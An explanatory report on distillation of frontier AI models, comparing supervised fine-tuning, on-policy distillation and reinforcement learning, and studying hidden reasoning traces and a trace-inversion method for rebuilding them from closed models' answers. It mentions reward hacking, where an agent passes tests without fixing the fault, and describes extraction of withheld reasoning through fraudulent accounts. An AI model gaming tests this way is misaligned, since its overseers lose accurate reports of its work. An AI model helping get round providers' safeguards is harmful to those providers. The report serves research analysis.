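# Whether reinforcement learning and agentic training make frontier AI capabilities harder to distill

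## Distillation, reinforcement learning and the argument between them

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions for customers, and they also distill each other's models. A company with far less computing power than the leading laboratories can pay for access to a leading model, train on millions of its answers, and gain some of the capabilities that the leader spent heavily to produce. The dispute is about leaders, the developers at the frontier of capability, and followers, those trying to catch up.

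Public accusations of distillation go back at least to early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, the American developer OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' step-by-step reasoning, which is hidden from users. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than it could develop them.

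Since OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in late 2024, more and more of the leading developers' progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A follower can therefore give its own model a skill by training it on a teacher model's outputs or by using RL. It is still unclear whether skills that the leaders obtain through RL are harder to copy from their models' outputs.

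### Four ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation in the narrow sense means training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities, a usage that goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The term is now commonly used more loosely, for training the student on the teacher's text. Both RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* and Interconnects make this distinction.

The difference comes from how a language model generates text, which it does one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, but the user sees only the token it picked.

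A small example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but six numbers, such as 15 and 30, are multiples of both. The answer is therefore 33 + 19 − 6 = 46, and counting those six twice gives the wrong answer of 52.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on a teacher's text, the follower sends a problem to the teacher, receives a worked solution and trains the student to reproduce it token by token. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this the dominant approach. By the RLHF Book's figures, the datasets grew from 52,000 prompts with roughly 190 tokens for each in Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts with more than 8,000 tokens for each in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for teaching reasoning. Much of the extra length is reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards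 an answer.

*Distillation on output probabilities* uses what the user does not see. Suppose that after "33 + 19" the teacher gives the minus sign a probability of 90% and the equals sign 8%. The student then learns which token comes next and also how tempting the wrong one is. Leaving out a setting that smooths the probabilities, training minimises

$$L = \sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

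where q is the teacher's distribution over the next token, p the student's, x with the subscript "<t" the text so far, and D a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) works out what happens when the follower has only text. The teacher's distribution shrinks to a single token with all the weight on it, D becomes the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that token, and the formula turns into ordinary SFT.

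Both methods normally train the student on text the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token. If the student writes "33 + 19 = 52", the teacher's low probability for the equals sign shows where the student left out the overlap. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's own text to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but the positions are ones a novice rarely reaches.

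A follower can also use the *teacher as a grader*, having it read the student's attempt and reply in words or with a mark. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the marks come from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. *EvoOPD* (2026) has the teacher diagnose the error, and the teacher can point out where the mistake is, what caused it or which constraint the student overlooked, or give a hint about the next step. A related method, generative adversarial distillation, trains a separate model to score the teacher's answers above the student's and then rewards the student for raising its own score.

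Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader of this kind, but how much such grading helps is disputed. The analyst Ben Thompson claimed that distillation now happens during RL, and Lambert responds to him in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders during RL and would not add much, and that the DeepSeek samples were too few to matter.

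### What a closed model gives away

A closed model runs only on its provider's machines. Outsiders reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts and get text back. This limits the distillation methods they can use.

| Method | Who writes the attempt | Feedback | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher's text | Teacher | Every token | Yes |
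| Output probabilities | Usually teacher | Every token, with the alternatives | No |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | No |
| Teacher as grader | Student | A mark or comment on the attempt | Yes |

The missing item in both "No" rows is the teacher's probabilities. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, has listed these probabilities ("logprobs") among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. A contributor to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. Switching off reasoning is not an option with the newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's model guide lists no such setting for it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide for developers who come from OpenAI's tools, marks the same field as always empty. Even when the field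 is available, it usually holds too little for on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

"Possible" here is a technical matter. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to train competing models on outputs, as Interconnects points out.

These technical limits don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, or to a developer's own models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), several developers, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, train a separate specialist with RL for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then merge the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation.

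### Reinforcement learning, step by step

RL needs no teacher. It needs a task with a result that something can check, which is why the literature often calls this form "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". With the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, one round goes like this:

1. The developer supplies the problem and the correct answer, 46. The model sees only the problem.
2. The model makes a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning trace and final answer. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* gives eight or more as typical.
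3. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, compares each final answer with 46. Say three attempts are right and score 1, while five are wrong and score 0.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average, 3/8, from each score. Right attempts come out at +5/8 and wrong ones at −3/8. Had all eight passed or all eight failed, every difference would be zero and the problem would teach nothing.
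5. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens of the right attempts become more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so.
6. The adjusted model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Checking for overlaps becomes a habit because attempts that include the check score better.

The model never gets a worked solution, so its feedback is limited. An attempt that ends in 52 may contain a correct count of the multiples of 3, but step 5 penalizes that part along with the rest. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an attempt yields a fixed number of bits of information regardless of its length, and at most one bit with a pass-or-fail grader.

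If the task is a long piece of software work instead of a sum, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, the model has to act as an agent, which means it uses tools to open files, edit them, run the program and read the results. It needs an environment, a copy of the program with its tools that the developer can reset to the same starting state for every attempt. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, did and received in return, which may run to hundreds of steps. The grader is typically a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.

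The cycle stays the same, but every part of it becomes more demanding. An attempt can take hours, and a single score at the end covers every decision along the way. Running tests is also a less reliable check than comparing an answer with the number 46. An agent may make a change that passes the tests without fixing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking. Someone also has to build the environments. DeepSeek reports generating more than 1,800 of them, in a passage quoted in *Post training with RL*.

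### Three meanings of "harder to distill"

People who say that RL makes models harder to distill may have any of three things in mind.

One is that *each output reveals less*. A student can learn less from a reply of "46" than from one that shows the whole count and the subtraction of the overlap.

Capabilities could also be harder to distill in the sense that *a student needs more outputs for the same gain*. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and it reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. If the skills that RL produces need even more outputs for each gain, copying them still works but requires more money, accounts and time.

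The last is that *a student ends further from the teacher however much data it collects*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while students trained on its outputs scored from 72.6% (32 billion parameters) down to 28.9% (1.5 billion). This comparison varies the size of the student, not the amount of text, so it doesn't show whether more text would have closed the gap.

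When each output carries less information, a student can need more outputs to reach the same score, or its score can level off at a lower maximum. Withholding probabilities should mostly increase the number of outputs needed, because sampled text is, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and enough of it leads to the same result. Withholding reasoning could be worse for the student and lower its maximum score, because even many more final answers may not supply the missing steps if it cannot work them out itself.

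### The two arguments

The argument that RL protects leaders has three premises:

1. Gains at the frontier come increasingly from RL.
2. What RL teaches depends on things that outputs do not show: the model's reasoning, its failed attempts, the environments it trained in and the graders that scored it.
3. Followers cannot cheaply supply what is missing.

So distillation closes less of the gap than it used to.

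In support of the first premise, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the rapid improvement of reasoning models to RL. Lambert says that before developers scaled RL up, SFT accounted for far more of what a model gained after its initial training, so copied text counted for more. The second premise rests on the fact that customers see the finished answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, but not the thousands of attempts that failed in training or the tests they failed. For the third, Interconnects argues that most of the computing power used in RL goes into generating attempts, and that the student has to generate these itself rather than take them from a rival's model. Epoch AI likewise expects that developers with little computing power will still have to set up environments and run the RL themselves.

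The opposing argument needs only two premises:

1. Outputs display the skill that RL found.
2. RL is cheap once the recipe is known, the recipe being the knowledge of which data, algorithms, settings and order of stages make a training run work.

So the shift to RL changes how a follower spends its effort and does little to keep it behind.

A student model that can learn from a teacher's successful outputs may not need the failed attempts that went into developing the teacher's skill. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture from Oakland University, likewise argues that training on a strong teacher's outputs often beats RL from scratch on a model of the same size, because passing knowledge on is more efficient than rediscovering it. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a teacher's outputs extend what a student can do only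 when they bring new knowledge. They suggest that copying reasoning patterns alone, like RL, would make the student more accurate without extending what it can do.

Epoch AI observes that several developers followed o1 with reasoning models of their own within months, some using several times less computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that distilled text is little more than a convenient way to get started, because RL can build on a very weak initial signal. As evidence, it cites DeepSeek, which trained one version of R1 by RL alone, with no example solutions to start from.

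That essay does not fully support either side. Its author accepts that the big gains come from RL and that distillation now contributes little to them, but argues that followers can still make progress without distillation. The claims that distillation closes less of the gap and that the gap grows are often made together, but the second follows from the first only if followers have no good substitute for the teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* identifies one substitute, a domestic industry of human experts who write and check training data. China largely lacks such an industry today, but Interconnected thinks it would appear once there was demand, and expects a complete cut-off from American models to be a temporary setback for the developers that rely on them.

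## Why a skill that is costly to find can be cheap to demonstrate

The argument that RL doesn't protect leaders from distillation starts from the premise that a model's outputs show the skill it learned through RL. The simplest test of that premise is a single problem, solved without tools, where the follower can read the teacher's full solution.

### One success in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a problem takes three unusual steps, and a student model hits on each of them one time in ten. It then solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. RL can only reinforce a solution that turns up among the model's own attempts. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts to train R1, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). With groups of that size, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

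$$1-(1-0.001)^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model needs an average of 1,000 attempts, or about 62 groups, to produce one success that can be rewarded.

DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, went through its questions only 1.6 times. A problem this hard would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of being solved even once in the whole run, unless practice on easier problems had improved the odds first. That does happen, because a habit such as checking a result can carry over from easy problems to hard ones. But the search then depends on a supply of easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

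A worked solution from a teacher shows all three steps at once. One way to measure the difference is in bits. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning*, give the average information in a pass-or-fail score as

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the chance of success. The score carries a full bit only when p is one half. At one success in 1,000 it carries about 0.011 bits, because the grader nearly always returns the fail that anyone would have predicted. A demonstration that resembles one of the student's own rare successes carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, since it singles out the one attempt in a thousand that works. By this measure, one demonstration is worth almost 900 graded attempts.

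A teacher's solution may also look unlike anything the student would write. Such a solution contains more information, but some of it is phrasing and layout, which the student copies along with the steps.

### DeepSeek's comparison of January 2025

DeepSeek tested search against demonstration on a real model. It took Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, and trained one copy with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy by SFT on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, and gave that copy no RL at all. The scores are the share of problems each copy solved at the first attempt:

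| Test | Trained by RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mostly easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, with the widest margin on the competition problems. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by RL alone need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distilled ones. Its early attempts at RL on a 7-billion-parameter model had not meaningfully improved AIME scores, because the model's answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A later RL run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for the 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's outputs.

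Distillation can pass on what a search has found, but someone has to do the search first. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* imply that the R1-Zero run took about 5.3 million attempts, on a model far larger than any of the students. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models (models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text) and RL on a larger scale.

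The comparison is well over a year old, and a better RL method might have narrowed the gap. R1 also started from a much larger base model than its students did, so the students may have benefited from capabilities R1 had before RL as well as those it gained from RL. The result shows that copying R1 was efficient, but it doesn't show that the students acquired the capabilities RL had added.

Two smaller experiments remove that ambiguity by using a teacher and student of the same size. Kim and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that solved 62.6% of a set of test problems, and a version of it trained with RL that solved 74.8%. After they fine-tuned the original model on correct solutions written by the RL version, it solved 74.2%. As a control, they fine-tuned the original on its *own* correct solutions, and it solved only 63.4%. The larger gain therefore depended on something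 in the RL version's solutions that the original's lacked, and ordinary SFT was enough to pass it on.

Chen and colleagues found the same with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL on 10,000 puzzles, had it write solutions to about 1,000 of them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those solutions. The fresh copy matched the RL version as soon as the fine-tuning ended. This is strong evidence that a model can learn from text what another model learned through RL.

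A follower, though, has no RL-trained version of its own model to learn from. It can learn only from somebody else's model, which writes differently and may rely on knowledge that the follower's model lacks.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Evidence from two years before R1 suggested the opposite. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT outputs. Their broad dataset contained roughly 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a public collection and 10,000 examples from chat servers.

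On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before, and sometimes worse, even though crowd workers rated about 70% of their outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more conversations did not help. In one example, a user asks how one family of RL algorithms improves on an older algorithm. The student's answer has an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's does, but its content is completely wrong.

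The students had learned ChatGPT's style. Raters without expertise, or without the time to check, could easily miss that the substance was absent.

Gudibande and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about topics covered in Wikipedia, in the format of an existing test, and trained on those alone. Accuracy on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. So imitation worked in 2023 as well, provided the examples covered the task. Training on a broad sample of chat did not transfer ChatGPT's abilities in general. They recommended building better base models, and thought imitation could still be useful to developers that had one.

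A reasoning trace shows a student model how to work through a problem: set it up, try something, check it, and go back if the check fails. The student can apply that procedure to problems it has never seen. A chat answer states conclusions, and a student that lacks the knowledge behind them can copy only their phrasing. Developers can also remove most of the bad traces before training by having a grader compare each final answer with the correct one.

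Traces are probably only part of the explanation. Gudibande and colleagues had recommended building stronger base models, and those of 2025 were much stronger than those of 2023. R1's training samples were also weighted towards the kinds of task on which DeepSeek then tested its students. No experiment here varies only one of these factors.

A small model can also learn the style of a stronger model's traces without learning to reason better. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on 690 traces from R1, it picked up phrases like "Wait" and "Let me check", but its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. This repeats the 2023 result, except that the student copied the mannerisms of a reasoning model instead of a chatbot. DeepSeek's successful students differed mainly in that they were trained on 800,000 samples rather than hundreds, and most of them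 were also larger.

### Whether RL teaches anything new

How much a follower misses by lacking the leader's RL depends on what RL adds to a model. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The 1.6% in the example above is a pass@16. With 256 attempts, the same model would solve its 1-in-1,000 problem about 23% of the time. For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

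Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as an example from Kim and colleagues shows. One model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third only 0.3% of the time. Another solves all three half the time. The uneven model has a higher pass@1, at 60% against 50%, but its pass@256 is only about 85%, while the steady model is almost certain to solve all three problems within 256 attempts. If training turned the steady model into the uneven one, accuracy on a single attempt would rise while the range of solvable problems shrank.

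Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL does something like this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way, on those problems and on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
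|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but pass@256 fell by about three points on those problems and about five on new ones. The same pattern appeared with other models and in programming and visual reasoning. With enough attempts, one base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Its RL-trained version could solve 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at producing solutions it could already reach, and doesn't give it new ones.

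A model given hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes guess right, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six problems from AIME 2024. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a solution has to pass a full set of software tests.

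Kim and colleagues sorted problems by how often the base model solved them in 256 attempts. After RL, the success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. They found that when every attempt at a hard problem fails, the easier problems in the same batch determine how the model changes, and that change can make the rare correct solution even rarer. On the test set, the model after RL never solved about one in six of the problems that the base model had solved one to four times.

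Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that RL only makes existing solutions more frequent. If that were all RL did, training the model on its own correct solutions should have produced a similar gain, but it produced almost none. Kim and colleagues infer that RL led to solutions of a quality absent from the model's earlier output. That may be too strong, since such solutions could have been present but rare. Still, RL seems to have done more than make the model more reliable.

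Other researchers report that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) for the finding that longer, carefully controlled RL does this. It also cites Wen and colleagues, who find that RL encourages correct reasoning when the measure considers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

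The run in the table above may have been too short to be conclusive. It included about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number in DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would overtake the base model. They also suggest that feedback from an environment might give agents experiences that the base model could not have produced itself. But pass@256 fell steadily during their training, so it isn't clear that more of the same training would have helped.

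### When distillation extends what a student can do

Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, unlike models trained with RL, beat its base model at every number of attempts, including the largest. They take this to mean that a teacher gives the student ways of reasoning it did not have.

Kim and colleagues asked which part of the teacher's text was responsible. They compared two students. DeepSeek had trained the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 800,000 R1 samples. Kim and colleagues trained the second only on problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, using up to four correct solutions to each from a stronger reasoning model. The second student could therefore learn better habits of reasoning, but in principle no new mathematics.

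Its accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, yet with many attempts it did no better than the base model. DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), while the base model solved 56.7% with either 256 or 512 attempts. The paper's claim that only new knowledge lets a student solve more problems is based on this difference.

The experiment supports a weaker claim. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is 21 solved versus 17. DeepSeek's student also saw at least 25 times as many examples. The other student, by design, never saw a solution to a problem it couldn't solve, so it may have failed on the hardest problems because training on easier ones isn't enough, whether or not knowledge matters.

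In 2026, Cai and colleagues had five models attempt each of their training problems 256 times. For each model, they selected 10 problems it solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve, then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20 before running RL. They repeated this process three times. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. If about 60 well-chosen solutions can produce that gain, the choice of problems matters more than the number of examples.

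The evidence is shaky, however. Before the extra training, one of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, although DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter student had scored 55.5% on them. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on the length of answers, probably lowered the models' scores, and some of the improvement may come from overcoming that problem. The models trained with ordinary RL also had neither the teacher's solutions nor the specially chosen problems, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

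### What this means for a follower

If Yue and colleagues are right, RL has mostly made the leader's model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. A follower with a similarly good base model would also find those solutions occasionally, and could make them reliable with its own RL or with demonstrations. The leader's advantage would then come more from its base model than from its RL. Gudibande and colleagues held a similar view in 2023.

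If long RL runs do produce new abilities, demonstrations become more valuable. A follower with a smaller RL budget might never generate a successful attempt to learn from, and the leader's output would supply one. The leader would therefore gain more by withholding that output.

The work on new knowledge affects which questions a follower should pay a teacher model to answer. Training on solutions to problems that the follower's model already solves occasionally will make that model more accurate, but to extend what it can do, the follower probably has to ask about problems on which all of the model's own attempts fail. It can find those problems cheaply by running its own model first, and then use the expensive teacher only for them.

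On either view of RL, a follower that can read full solutions needs far less compute than one that has to search for them. In the successful experiments, the student model trained on text that set out the steps, but developers of the leading closed models now largely withhold that text.

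## Hidden reasoning: what is withheld and what a student loses

DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's full written reasoning. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually see the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

### What providers return

OpenAI began hiding reasoning in September 2024 with o1, and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its announcement gave competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for problems such as the model trying to manipulate someone. OpenAI argued that such monitoring works only if the model can reason freely, and it didn't want to show customers the unfiltered text.

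Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning, and Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic has summarised reasoning by default since its next major model, Claude Opus 4, according to a security blogger's account of its August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Google also moved from raw reasoning to summaries in 2025.

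*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, all three companies returned either a heavily condensed summary or no readable reasoning. Their APIs also return an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends this block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the block as a reference that Anthropic's API uses to look up the raw reasoning.

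Some interfaces return no reasoning at all. For *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent a question to Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a third party's interface. They were billed for 9,949 tokens but received only the answer. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, still show their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses them for comparison with closed models.

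Providers charge for hidden reasoning, so their APIs report how many tokens it took. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) used these counts to measure how much is left out of the reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The median summary had about 592 tokens, and the median reasoning trace was about 4.2 times as long as its summary. These figures exclude empty summaries, and other models' ratios may differ.

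As Panfilov and colleagues and Anthropic report, outsiders have in practice recovered hidden traces, and providers have moved to close the gap.

### Why answers alone teach so little

A reasoning model's answer usually includes some working as well as the final result. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to find the number *k* that makes one combination of two vectors parallel to another. GPT-5.4 mini's answer shows the equations and their solution, −1/3. OpenAI said in 2024 that it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, so some of this detail is deliberate. A student can learn a correct solution from such an answer, but not how the teacher found it, what else the teacher tried or how it checked the result.

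The summary for the same problem is less useful. It contains a plan to compute one vector, then the other, then set up a proportion, with a note that each step should be clear. It includes none of the calculations and misstates the first step. A student that imitates this text learns to describe a plan for solving the problem without carrying it out.

A student trained only on answers also learns to skip the reasoning, and even the leading models do much worse without it. Luo and colleagues gave several closed models 80 competition mathematics problems with reasoning off and then on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 25.0% without reasoning and 97.5% with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42.5% to 77.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 72.5% to 86.3%. On 100 programming problems, Sol went from 47% to 90%.

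A student that learns only from Sol's final answers is therefore learning to answer without hidden reasoning, which often fails even for Sol. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model with its reasoning switched off can still work through steps in its visible answer. That may be one reason Opus 4.8 lost less than the others. But on the hardest problems, models clearly rely heavily on the reasoning that providers withhold.

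### Rebuilding the missing steps

A follower can try to write the missing reasoning itself. Zhang and colleagues call their method for this *trace inversion*. It relies on the fact that a follower can read the traces of open models, even if it can't read those of the teacher it wants to copy:

1. An open reasoning model, which serves as a stand-in for the closed teacher, solves a set of problems. The follower keeps its traces and answers.
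2. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the closed teacher's summaries.
3. The follower trains a rebuilding model to write the full trace when it sees the problem, the answer and the summary.
4. The follower sends other problems to the closed teacher. The rebuilding model turns each answer and summary into a detailed trace.
5. The student trains on the problems, the rebuilt traces and the teacher's answers.

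Step 3 is ordinary SFT with some extra information. For a problem x, answer y, summary b and trace t, training minimises

$$L = -\log p(t \mid x, y, b)$$

where p is the probability that the rebuilding model gives to the trace. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without b, for teachers that provide no summary.

The rebuilding model has an easier task than the student because it already has the final answer. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a model given the answer 46 can calculate that 33 + 19 is six too many and look for the reason. The rebuilt trace doesn't have to match the teacher's real reasoning, as long as a student can learn from it.

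To measure how much of the benefit of full traces this method preserves, Zhang and colleagues treated R1 as if its reasoning were hidden. They used 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic to train the rebuilding model, and put another 10,000 to R1. The stand-in was the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

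| What Qwen trained on | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| R1's answers and summaries of its traces | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 30.9% |
| R1's full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

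Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's scores on all three tests, and adding summaries recovered little of the loss. On JEEBench, training on full traces raised the score by 15.4 points, compared with 8.0 points for traces rebuilt with the help of summaries and 1.4 for traces rebuilt from answers alone. MATH-500 is less informative because even full traces added just one point there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that test.

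The other student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also gained roughly half as much from rebuilt traces as from full ones on MATH-500. Its score rose from 42.1% to 50.2% with rebuilt traces and to 59.6% with full ones. On JEEBench it did about as well with either. But on the programming test, every form of training lowered its score, even training on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the style of the traces, which suits mathematics better than code, and to differences in format. All these scores were measured after SFT alone, and later RL can nearly remove the advantage of full traces.

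The choice of stand-in probably makes the method look better than it is. DeepSeek had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, so its traces already resembled R1's reasoning. A follower wouldn't have such a stand-in for a teacher whose reasoning had always been hidden.

### What the closed model added

The test on GPT-5.4 mini avoids this problem because its traces were hidden. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, using the same small stand-in. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 19.7% that Qwen scored after training on the stand-in's own traces, but that training had made Qwen worse. Compared with Qwen before either training, the rebuilt traces raised scores by 3.3 points on JEEBench and 2.0 on MATH-500, and lowered them by 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench.

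Zhang and colleagues then used R1 as the stand-in. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench, the same as when it was trained directly on R1's traces without querying GPT-5.4 mini. On MATH-500, Qwen did better with the rebuilt traces (76.0% against 72.2%), while Llama did better with R1's own (59.6% against 52.4%). R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so using the closed model added little.

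Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. After training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, Qwen fell to 1.6% on JEEBench and solved nothing on LiveCodeBench. It probably picked up a format that the tests couldn't score, or a habit of describing work without doing it, because it can't have lost almost all its ability after three passes through 10,000 examples, most of them competent solutions. The very large gains that Zhang and colleagues report over this baseline are therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning the student acquired.

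These results suggest that hiding reasoning hinders a follower most when its own reasoning models are weak. A follower close behind the leader already has a model that writes good traces for most problems, but it still needs help with the problems that model can't solve. For those, the rebuilding model has to fill in steps that the follower's best model couldn't find, using only the answer and perhaps a summary. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores for such problems separately.

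Cost is not an obstacle at this scale, as Zhang and colleagues put the cost of asking GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions at $173.28. More questions helped, but with diminishing returns. With R1 as the stand-in, Qwen scored 38.8% on JEEBench after 5,000 questions, 43.7% after 10,000 and 44.5% after 15,000.

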